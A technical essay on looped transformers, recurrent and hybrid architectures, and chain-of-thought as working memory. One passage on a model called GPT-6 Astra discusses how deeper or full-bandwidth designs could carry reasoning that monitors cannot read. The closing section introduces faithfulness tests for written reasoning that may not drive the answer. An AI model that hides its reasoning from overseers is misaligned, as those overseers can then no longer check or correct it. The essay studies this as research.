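Ouro's developers trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights on 7.7 trillion tokens, and it competes with ordinary models several times its size. The 2.6-billion-weight version runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 layer runs per forward pass, so Gao and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would be with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion weights. They apply the same rule to Huginn with 32 loops and get 112 billion, which seems too high because only four of Huginn's eight layers repeat. With 32 loops it makes 132 layer runs, about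 16 times as many as in a single pass, rather than 32 times.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the trade-off directly. They trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers per token. In the ordinary models, all 20 layers had their own weights. In the others, a shared block ran two, four or eight times, and the more often it ran, the fewer layers it contained. Computation per token was almost equal at the same width. They then fitted a formula for the number of weights an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well from the same amount of training text:

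N_eff = N_once + r^φ · N_rec

N_once counts the weights outside the loop, N_rec counts those inside it, and r is the number of loops. A φ of 1 would mean that repeating a layer helps as much as adding a new one, and a φ of 0 would mean that it doesn't help at all. The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53, so four loops multiply the value of the looped weights by 4^0.46, or about 1.9. A looped model with 410 million weights matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

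The value of φ depends on the design. Passing two parallel residual streams instead of one from loop to loop raised it to 0.65. Updating the weights using only the last few loops, a common way to save training time, lowered it to 0.38.

These figures measure how well the models predict text, which depends heavily on stored knowledge. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems or simple reasoning tasks, and they consider the effect on reasoning unresolved. In an earlier comparison at equal compute, by Saunshi and colleagues in 2025, looped models were worse at predicting text and recalling facts but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. *Beyond Parameters*, another 2025 study that Raschka describes, found that repeating layers while holding the number of weights constant improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much a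 model could memorise. Looping may therefore help a model use facts even though it does little to help it store them.

Researchers can also restore a looped model's missing weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, extra feed-forward parts (the experts) add little computation because each token uses only a few. *SMELT* (2026) uses such experts to closely match a looped model and an ordinary one in computation per token, number of weights outside the input and output tables, and cache size. The looped model runs the middle half of its layers twice, and has narrower vectors and more experts to keep the match. Across four sizes, the largest with 54 billion weights, it needed an estimated 6.8 to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. The benefit was largest on code. This doesn't contradict the results of Schwethelm and colleagues, whose looped models had fewer weights.

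The case for Loopie relies on a comparison at roughly equal training time, a looser standard than equal computation. The larger version has 20 billion weights, of which 2 billion are active for any one token, and it makes two loops. Gao and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model that has 30 billion weights and 3 billion active. Both trained on 800 billion tokens, and Loopie was ahead from about 600 billion onwards. Loopie did roughly 1.42 times as much layer computation in about the same time, because storing half as many layers freed memory for larger batches, which the processors handled more efficiently. The comparison is sensible for someone paying for processor time, but it doesn't show that looping gets more out of each operation.

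The comparison also gives little evidence about long reasoning, since the score was an average over eight tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense. Loopie's much stronger reasoning appeared after further training on 2 trillion tokens of worked tasks and then reinforcement learning on mathematics. We can't attribute that improvement to looping without comparing Loopie with an ordinary model that had the same training. Gao and colleagues chose two loops because the first repetition brought the largest gain, and Nanbeige's developers stopped at two for much the same reason.

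### Loops added to a finished model

Adding a loop to a trained model avoids the expense of training a looped model from the start. Sukthanker and Cameron tested this on Qwen models, comparing each looped model with the same model trained on the same data without the loop. The loops repeated about a quarter of the layers. After a short training run, the looped model with 0.8 billion weights averaged 48.3% on GSM8K and MATH-500, compared with 44.2% without the loop. At 4 billion weights, the model scored 82.3% with the loop and 82.7% without it, and at 9 billion, 85.9% with the loop and 86.5% without it. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant.

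At the larger sizes, the loop also added nothing on a harder set of tests that included competition mathematics. Those tests left room to improve, since the 9-billion-weight model scored 7.9 points higher on them than the 4-billion one. So easy tests probably don't explain why the loops failed.

The small model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens and never gave an answer. A much simpler remedy is to cut off its reasoning shortly before the limit and make it answer. Here are the results for two training runs, with the cost relative to the first row:

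| Version with 0.8 billion weights | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 54.7% | 33.0% | 1.00 |
| Loop | 61.2% | 35.1% | 1.20 |
| No loop, forced to answer | 63.8% | 44.6% | 0.96 |
| Loop, forced to answer | 68.5% | 44.6% | 1.18 |
| No loop, forced to answer, three times the training | 68.4% | 51.9% | 0.95 |
| Loop, forced to answer, three times the training | 74.0% | 54.2% | 1.13 |

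Forcing an answer helped the ordinary model more than the loop did, and it required no extra resources. The looped model still did better when both models were forced to answer, so the loop did more than help the model finish its answers. Comparing the second row with the third would not have shown this. Nobody knows why only the smallest model benefited.

Sukthanker and Cameron also trained tiny models with 113 million weights from scratch. The looped model predicted text slightly better than an otherwise identical model without looping, but worse than an ordinary model trained on more text with the same amount of computation.

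### Replacing written steps with loops

If a loop can do the work of a written step, a looped model should be able to write less. Saunshi and colleagues proved that loops can simulate written steps one for one, and Zhou and Lu proved that one network can divide the work between the two in different proportions. Their paper is pure theory, with no trained model. They construct a looped transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For a machine that takes t steps and uses s memory cells, the resources needed are, up to constant factors:

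- a context window of s / L tokens
- t · s^(1/k) / L generated tokens

L is the number of loops per token, and k is a whole number fixed in advance. A larger k means fewer tokens but more attention heads. With a million cells and k = 3, a network without loops writes on the order of 100 tokens for each machine step, and ten loops reduce this to about 10. The saving is limited because L may not grow faster than s^(1/k).

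The proof is difficult because each loop has its own cache. Suppose the network makes three loops per token and does one small step of the calculation in each. A symbol stored six steps ago was stored exactly two tokens ago in the same loop, so the network can read it, but a symbol stored five steps ago is in another loop's cache, which the network can't read. Zhou and Lu arrange the machine's memory in queues, with lengths chosen so that the number of steps between storing a symbol and reading it is always a multiple of the number of loops. They assume that the cache starts with the right entries already loaded, and they don't count the work of loading them.

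The construction writes down only every L-th state of the calculation, so a short text could hide a long calculation. Ordinary training probably would not produce such a network. Training on text rewards the right next token but gives no direct guidance on the steps in between, and Zhou and Lu suspect that those steps would be hard to learn when L is large.

### Two very small puzzle solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million weights, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has about 7 million. Both came out in 2025 and solve sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles without writing out any reasoning. Gao and colleagues cite such results as a sign that recurrence is suited to discovering rules.

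HRM has two kinds of recurrence. Within the model, a slow module and a fast module update each other, an arrangement its developers compared to the brain. An outer loop runs the model repeatedly, each time starting from its previous state to refine its answer, and training corrects the model after every round. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) to find out which part mattered.

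Replacing the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the model's score on ARC-AGI-1 only from 39.0% to 35.7%, while removing the outer loop of repeated refinement lowered it to 19%. The model also kept much of its score when ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs from the puzzles in the evaluation set, so it had apparently learned those particular puzzles more than a general skill.

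TRM fits this account because it replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network, keeps the refinement, and reportedly scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Recurrence seems to help these models, but much of the benefit comes from repeatedly correcting a draft during training. Both models are also trained on a single kind of puzzle, so their results are weak evidence about language models.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

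About two days before Astra's release, the news magazine The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. In a statement that Raschka reproduces, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to what he called "confused reporting" by saying that the computation graph depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

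Pachocki's statement is compatible with looping but doesn't establish it. As Sheffield and colleagues note, a network of 60 layers that runs twice is about as deep as one with 120 different layers. Raschka makes the same point about the statement, though he thinks it highly likely that Astra loops in some form. The statement seems to exclude a design like the full-bandwidth transformer, in which vectors could carry an unreadable chain of reasoning along the whole text. But that depends on how Pachocki counted depth, which he didn't explain.

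GPT-4 is also an old point of comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's later models may have been somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. The extra depth could matter. According to the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their small networks, a network with 24 layers can follow sequences more than five times as long as one with 12, though a general model would probably gain much less.

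Astra's large gains when answering at once are consistent with a deeper network, but they could have other causes. Raschka mainly credits better training methods and data, and considers looping a small adjustment. Experiments on smaller models also support some caution, since adding loops to finished models with 4 and 9 billion weights produced no measurable gain, and looping in *SMELT* saved at most 18% of training computation. Neither result rules out a larger effect in a model trained to loop from the start at Astra's scale, particularly on questions where it can't write anything down.

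The same problem affects claims about Astra's written reasoning, which is harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Looping doesn't stop a model from writing out its steps, although it may reduce the need for them. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth could plausibly be part of the cause, while Pachocki attributes the general decline in monitorability to causes unrelated to architecture.

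Showing that looping caused Astra's gains would require comparing it with a model trained in the same way and with the same computation, but without loops. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol isn't enough, because the two models may differ in size, data and training as well as in depth.

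## Networks that carry a state along the text

A looped transformer repeats its layers at one position before it moves on. A recurrent network repeats a single update from one token to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector for token t, hₜ is the recurrent state after that token, and f is the same trained function at every step. Each token adds one update, so the chain of updates is as long as the text.

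Unlike a transformer's cache, the state stays the same size however long the text gets. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache of one ordinary attention layer at 128 mebibytes and the state of one recurrent layer at 1.05 mebibytes.

### One number for a light switch

Suppose a text consists of 0s and 1s, where a 1 flips a light switch and a 0 leaves it alone. The light starts off, and the question is whether it ends up on. This problem is called parity, because the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, describe a recurrent network that solves it with a state of one number:

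hₜ = a · hₜ₋₁ + b

When the token is 0, a is 1 and b is 0, so the state doesn't change. When the token is 1, a is −1 and b is 1, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the state starts at 0 and the text is 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes 1, 1, 0 and then 1, so the light is on. The same rule works for a million tokens.

A transformer can instead count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. But the count needs more bits as the text grows, and the answer changes every time the count goes up by one, which makes the odd-or-even check hard to learn. Grazzi and colleagues trained several networks on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens, tested them on sequences of 40 to 256, and scored them from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The transformer scored 0.02. A recurrent network called sLSTM scored 1.00, but Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023 that many language models use, scored 0.00.

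### Updates that run in parallel

In older recurrent networks, f is nonlinear, so a computer has to finish one state before it can start on the next. This makes training on long texts slow. State-space models, a family that includes S4 and Mamba, use a linear update instead:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

The matrix Aₜ transforms the old state, and Bₜ adds the new token. If the state starts at zero, the whole chain can be written as a sum:

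hₜ = Σⱼ (Aₜ · Aₜ₋₁ · … · Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼxⱼ

Each token contributes its own term, multiplied by the matrices of all the tokens after it. Processors can combine the matrices in pairs, as with the swaps of cups.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues proved that the designs that made this practical had lost the main advantage of recurrence. S4 uses the same matrix for every token, so the product is a power of one matrix. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others, and the product is a set of ordinary multiplications. Threshold circuits of constant depth can compute both products, so S4 and Mamba are in TC⁰ and have the same probable limit on the cups problem as transformers. Diagonal matrices are a poor fit for cups because they give the same product in any order, but the order of the swaps matters.

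An earlier proof showed that linear state-space models could imitate any recurrent network, but Merrill and colleagues explain that the proof assumed an unlimited number of layers.

They also trained networks on three tasks with 60 possible states each, and looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy at each sequence length. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every length. On the two tasks where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. One of those two tasks is in TC⁰, so the theorem can't explain the difficulty there. Perhaps these networks can't represent a solution, or perhaps training doesn't find one. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer, and often needed fewer, so they seem somewhat better at tracking state in short sequences.

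Merrill and colleagues propose two fixes. One is to make the update nonlinear again, which makes parallel training difficult. The other is to use a full matrix that depends on the token and can mix the numbers in the state. A one-layer network of this kind learned all three tasks, but full matrices require too much computation for large models, so later designs use simpler ones that can still perform a swap.

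### Negative multipliers and swaps

A multiplier of −1 is enough to track parity, without any mixing. Mamba fails because its multipliers lie between 0 and 1. On a long run of 1s, a state with such a multiplier approaches one value instead of alternating, and with limited precision the states for odd and even counts eventually become indistinguishable. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved this limit for diagonal matrices with such multipliers in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*.

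Grazzi and colleagues extended the proof to other matrices, using their eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it doesn't turn, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the vector. If no eigenvalue is negative or complex, a linear recurrent network can't solve parity at every length. They therefore replace each multiplier s with 2s − 1, which stretches the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] and requires no extra computation. With this change, Mamba's parity score rose from 0.00 to 1.00. The multiplier also has to depend on the token, because a fixed −1 would reverse the state at every 0 as well as every 1. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) examines this requirement.

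Swaps need a richer matrix, and a design called DeltaNet has one. It treats the state as a table of values stored under keys. At each token it looks up the value under the current key k and replaces a share β of it with a new value. The matrix for this update is

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing and k has length one. Suppose two numbers in the state are 3 and 7, and k is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, both numbers become 5. With β = 2, they become 7 and 3, which is a swap. The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so the two numbers can move towards each other but can't change places. Grazzi and colleagues allowed values up to 2.

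They then tested the networks on rearrangements of five objects. When every token was a single swap or no change, a one-layer extended DeltaNet learned the task, while a five-layer original DeltaNet failed on sequences slightly longer than those in training. When a token could be any rearrangement, every network failed before it reached 30 tokens. Rearranging five objects can take four swaps, but DeltaNet performs only one update per token. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens helped, and a five-layer extended DeltaNet could then follow about 50 rearrangements.

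In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) solve this problem by making several updates per token. With n updates, one layer can handle any rearrangement that moves up to n + 1 objects, but the recurrence takes n times as long. In their experiments, a single layer with two updates per token learned to track three objects. They proved that two layers are enough with one update per token, but here too training didn't find the most compact solution, and the network needed three layers.

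RWKV-7, which Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, can also copy one entry of the state over another. Peng and colleagues proved that this lets a constant number of layers track any system with a finite number of states. But their released language models, the largest with 2.9 billion weights, allow only part of the negative range because training was unstable, so they may not be able to track every system the proof covers. Grazzi and colleagues trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights on the full range without this instability.

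### What a fixed-size state forgets

A state of fixed size can't store an arbitrarily long text exactly, because it has only a limited number of possible values. In principle, though, the 1.05-mebibyte state holds about 8.8 million bits, which could store some 520,000 tokens at 17 bits each.

In practice, recurrent networks lose details much sooner. In one of the *Olmo Hybrid* experiments, small networks read a line of code containing a list of bits and then had to give the bit at a certain position. A network with only recurrent layers got 83% right for lists of 64 bits and 68% for lists of 128. Guessing would get 50%, and the transformer was almost perfect. A list of 128 bits would fit into eight 16-bit numbers, so the recurrent network didn't run out of space.

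The more likely cause is interference between entries. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo Hybrid, for example, each recurrent head uses keys of 96 numbers, and at most 96 such keys can be at right angles to one another. With more entries than that, some keys overlap, and looking up one value also returns a bit of the others. Some designs let old entries fade to make room, but Peng and colleagues point out that fading can't remove only the values stored under particular keys.

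The same weakness appears in networks trained on ordinary text. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) cites a comparison in which Mamba did worse than transformers at copying text and looking up numbers in a phone book.

### Recurrence and attention together

Hybrid models combine the two kinds of layer. Qwen3.5 has the same three-to-one mix as Solar Open 2, according to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). A hybrid saves memory and can also solve problems that neither kind of layer solves alone.

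For example, a program might store a long list of bits, give five variables a position in the list each, swap the variables many times, and finally read the bit at the position in variable a. This requires both tracking and recall. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can do it for lists and swap sequences of any length, and that one change from recurrent layers to attention, or the reverse, is enough. They then trained small networks on tracking, recall and the combination:

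| Task | Transformer | Recurrent only | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Falls quickly | Near-perfect | Near-perfect | 36% at 128 updates |
| Recall | Near-perfect | 68% at 128 bits | Perfect | Perfect |
| Both together | Falls | Falls | Near-perfect | 57% at 128 swaps |

Guessing would give about 20% on the first task and 50% on the other two. The training programs for tracking and the combined task included lines that revealed intermediate values, which gave the networks more help than ordinary text would.

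The larger test compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a similar transformer. Both have about 7 billion weights. Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long texts, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0% at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9%, but part of this gap comes from a different method of preparing the model for long texts. With Olmo 3's method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9%. At 4,000 tokens, it did slightly worse than Olmo 3. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers can look back only 4,096 tokens, so this comparison doesn't show that recurrence beats full attention on long texts.

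The evidence that state tracking caused the improvement is weak. After the main stage of training, Olmo Hybrid was better at mathematics (27.0% against 23.3%) but worse at code (17.1% against 19.6%), where one would expect tracking variables to help most. It became slightly better at code only after further training. Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller hybrids without negative eigenvalues, and these predicted text about as well as those with them, although the same change ruined tracking in the small test networks. The ability to perform exact swaps is probably not the main reason hybrids learn faster.

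Most current hybrids lack that ability. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 all use recurrent layers without the negative range. If the theorem by Grazzi and colleagues applies to these layers, they can't even solve parity at every length on their own.

Researchers are still studying what the recurrent layers do in a trained hybrid. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* tested hybrids by having them read a text, then keeping either the attention cache or the recurrent state and resetting the other before asking a question. It concludes that the model can't look up particular items in the recurrent state. But *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) argues that recurrent layers still help with retrieval by building the query that attention then uses.

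Hybrids have their own limits. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves lower bounds on how large a hybrid must be to perform retrievals that depend on one another, as in the question about Einstein's birthplace.

### Inferring a rule and running it forward

Tracking tasks give the network one change at a time, and the network learns the rules in training. In *Beyond Memorization*, Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2026) gave networks the harder task of inferring an unfamiliar rule and then applying it several times.

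They used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its neighbours. If a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and the ends of the row are joined, then seven cells develop like this:

0001000 → 0010100 → 0100010 → 1010101

In the main experiment, each row had 20 cells, and a rule determined each cell's next value from its current value and those of two neighbours on each side. Five cells have 32 possible patterns, which allows 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion. The networks received ten successive rows, but not the rule, and had to predict the row one, two, three or four steps later. They trained on 950,000 examples and were tested on rules that didn't appear in training, so they couldn't succeed by memorising the training rules.

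It also could not easily skip the intermediate steps. A cell's value two steps ahead depends on nine cells in the current row, which have 512 possible patterns. Ten rows contain only 160 examples of a cell two steps later, too few to work out the two-step rule directly. The practical method is to infer the one-step rule and apply it twice.

A four-layer transformer predicted the next row with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy was 40% two steps ahead and below 25% three or four steps ahead. Mamba and the LSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network from 1997, also learned to predict one step ahead but failed at two.

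Adding layers improved three-step prediction up to about 12 layers, but four-step prediction remained poor even with 16. Widening the vectors helped little. A transformer that passes a memory from one segment of the text to the next could predict two steps, perhaps because working in segments made it store the rule and the current row separately. Adaptive computation, which lets a network repeat its layers a variable number of times, let the ordinary transformer predict about one more step.

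The transformer improved most when it could generate tokens before giving the final row. With reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final row, it reached three steps this way. When it was trained to write out the intermediate rows, it was more than 90% accurate at up to four steps, the most tested. Predicting the intermediate rows all at once, without feeding them back in, didn't help on its own.

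Rodkin and colleagues also turned the task into a game about friends who raise or lower their hands, and gave it to larger language models. In an easy version with seven players, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 72% at one step and 69% at four. Its true accuracy may be higher, because another model extracted the answers and did so correctly only about 80% of the time. No model exceeded 10% on a version with 20 players and the wider rule. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

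The LSTM's failure is the most informative result about recurrence. In theory, an LSTM can track any system with a finite number of states. A shortage of updates doesn't seem to explain the failure. The LSTM normally makes one update per token, which leaves few for future rows after it reads the last known row, but neither it nor Mamba improved when adaptive computation allowed more. Rodkin and colleagues suspect that the hidden state is a bottleneck. The rule and one row take up only 52 bits, so the problem is presumably learning to store them in a usable form.

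A state is therefore not enough for reasoning, at least in small networks like these. The LSTM had a state but couldn't apply a new rule twice, while an ordinary transformer could apply a new rule four times once it had learned to write down each row.

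## Written reasoning as working memory

Writing down each row let the transformer in Rodkin and colleagues' experiments feed results from the top of the network back to the bottom. Inside the network, a layer's results reach only the layers above it. Once the model writes a result as a token, the next forward pass reads that token at layer 1 and can use every layer for the next step.

### One swap at a time

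In the cups example, a model that is free to write can put down the whole row after each of the four swaps:

1. C B A D E
2. C B E D A
3. C D E B A
4. D C E B A

To write one letter, a forward pass has to find the next swap in the list and the last complete row, then copy a letter from that row. The third swap exchanges cups 2 and 4, so the second letter of row 3 is the D from the fourth place in row 2, and the first letter stays the same. The thousandth swap is no harder than the third, so the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives 45 layers as enough to combine a thousand swaps in one pass. Writing out the rows takes 5,000 tokens, but each token needs only a small, fixed number of layers. In Qwen3-32B, 5,000 passes run 320,000 layers in sequence.

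Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. In symbols,

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text after k steps, M is the model together with the software that picks a token, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end.

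The person in this comparison loses every thought that isn't on the board, but later positions in a transformer can read unwritten results from earlier ones through the cache, as with Claude's planned rhyme "rabbit". These results still move only upwards through the layers, so a chain with more steps than the model has layers must pass through written tokens.

### What written steps add in theory

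Theorists treat written steps as a resource, like time or memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for transformers with a fixed number of layers. Where n is the length of the input, and the precision is about log n bits:

- With on the order of log n steps, a transformer can still solve only problems in TC⁰.
- With on the order of n steps, it can solve everything that a Turing machine solves in linear time, but nothing that takes much more than quadratic time.
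- With a polynomial number of steps (up to nᵏ for some fixed k), it can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- With no limit on the number of steps, it can imitate any Turing machine.

A looped transformer can solve the cups problem with about log n loops, but log n written steps add little because each step passes on only one token, while each loop passes on full vectors at every position. A text of about log n tokens can take only polynomially many forms, so a threshold circuit can check all of them in parallel and pick out the one that the transformer would have written.

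The polynomial result has two halves. A computer can calculate each forward pass in polynomial time, so a polynomial number of passes can't solve anything that takes longer than polynomial time. For the other half, the transformer imitates a Turing machine and writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved along the tape. The difficulty is that the text never contains the tape itself, so the transformer has to work out which symbol is under the head. Suppose the machine has taken three steps:

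1. At cell 0, it wrote *a* and moved right.
2. At cell 1, it wrote *b* and moved right.
3. At cell 2, it wrote *c* and moved left.

Attention adds up the moves (+1, +1, −1), which puts the head at cell 1. It then finds the most recent step at cell 1, which was step 2, and reads the *b*. This takes a fixed number of layers however long the machine has been running.

One might still suspect that beyond some number of steps, further writing adds nothing. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there is no such ceiling. They write CoT(r(n)) for the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with at most a constant times r(n) written steps. For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0,

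CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

This means the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left and more. For example, some problems can be solved in n^1.01 steps but not in n steps.

The proof begins with a classic theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. A computer can imitate a transformer's r written steps in at most about r³ steps, and a transformer can imitate a computer with one token per step. Together, these facts imply that a transformer can solve more problems with r⁹ written steps than with r.

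To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues add blank symbols to the input. Suppose n steps and n² steps could solve the same problems. A problem that n³ steps can solve takes a million steps on an input of length 100. If blanks lengthen that input to 1,000, a million is the square of the new length, so by assumption, about 1,000 steps would be enough. The transformer can write the 900 blanks itself, and the total is still far below 100², or 10,000. So n² steps would solve everything that n³ steps can. Repeating the argument would eventually show that n steps can do as much as n⁹, which is false.

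Like the earlier theorems about layers and loops, these results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating such results to trained models is a central challenge. The theorems also describe inputs that grow without limit, so they can't show that 2,000 tokens of reasoning are better than 1,000 for any particular question.

### Where written steps help

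Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave three models from 2024 five standard tests, asking once for a direct answer and once for reasoning first. Each test supplied 800 questions, except for HumanEval, which has 164. The table shows the percentage correct, first for direct answers and then with written steps. (ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions and has nothing to do with the ARC-AGI puzzles.)

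| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written steps raised the mathematics scores by 54 to 68 points but hardly changed the scores on knowledge and science questions. Kurtulush had predicted that the steps would lower those scores, but they didn't. This agrees with a larger review that Kurtulush cites, in which Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. On MMLU, 95% of the benefit came from items whose question or response contained an equals sign.

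Within the mathematics tests, the benefit grew with the number of steps a problem needed. Kurtulush estimated this number from the calculations in the GSM8K solutions and from the number of equations in MATH. These are the percentages for Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Test and way of answering | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, written steps | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
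| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, written steps | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

The last group has only 14 GSM8K questions, so the 7.1% is a single correct answer. The direct scores in the study's HumanEval breakdown average about 16%, which can't be right if the overall score was 62.2%.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the results on GSM8K. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, written steps still added about 60 to 65 points.

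One flaw in the study, which Kurtulush admits, is that the direct answers didn't come from a single forward pass. For these answers, the models could write up to 32 tokens on most of the tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, and every token takes its own pass. Thirty-two tokens leave room for "12 × 3 = 36, 36 + 5 = 41", so some direct answers may have included a little working. The longer responses also gave the models both more computation and a place to store results, and this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

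The theory behind the study doesn't explain its results either. Kurtulush started from a theorem by Chen and colleagues about what a transformer can't do in one pass. For these models, the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts of at least about 10^(10^34) tokens, but the test questions were a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long.

Direct answers can fail quickly on a more artificial task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The prompt then listed some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. It contained everything the model needed, including the order in which to look up the words. The researchers measured the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even the largest models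 tested managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, a version of it trained to reason in writing, managed more than a hundred. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

These models are now old, but the result is still useful because addition doesn't need a long chain of steps. A network could look up all the numbers in parallel and add them in pairs, as with the cups. In theory, the models didn't need written steps for lists this short, yet the steps helped enormously. Apparently the models had learned to add one number after another in writing, but hadn't learned the parallel method well.

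### Where written steps hurt

The smallest Qwen model scored 28.7 points lower on HumanEval when it had to explain its program before writing it. Kurtulush has no explanation for this. The comparison is between writing code directly and writing an explanation followed by code, and it provides little evidence of what the model's layers can do alone.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found a clearer case in logic. They generated more than 23 million statements with proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to decide whether a statement was true. Some models learned to write the proof first and others to give the verdict immediately. They trained the models only on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

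The result depended on the kind of problem. The models that wrote proofs usually did better on two collections, in which the statements were very varied and most of the proofs fairly short. The models that answered at once did better on the other two, in which the statements were much more alike. The largest difference was about 50 points, for a model with 7 billion weights on variations of the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. Proofs of such statements can become exponentially long.

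Many of the failures were proofs that never ended, so the model gave no verdict. The models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong judgements than the direct models. The direct models may also have found a shortcut, which is easier when the statements resemble one another.

This differs from Vompa and Tammet's experiment, where written proofs kept their advantage on problems longer than those in training. But their longest proofs took 12 steps, and the pigeonhole proofs can be much longer. Writing seems to help as long as the model can keep going without losing its place. Tong and colleagues trained on proofs from a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends, so their results may not apply to models that learned through reinforcement learning to choose their own steps.

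### Cutting and altering the steps

A model may write sensible steps that don't affect its answer. One way to check is to change the steps and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and later researchers have often adapted them. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the written reasoning averaged only four sentences.

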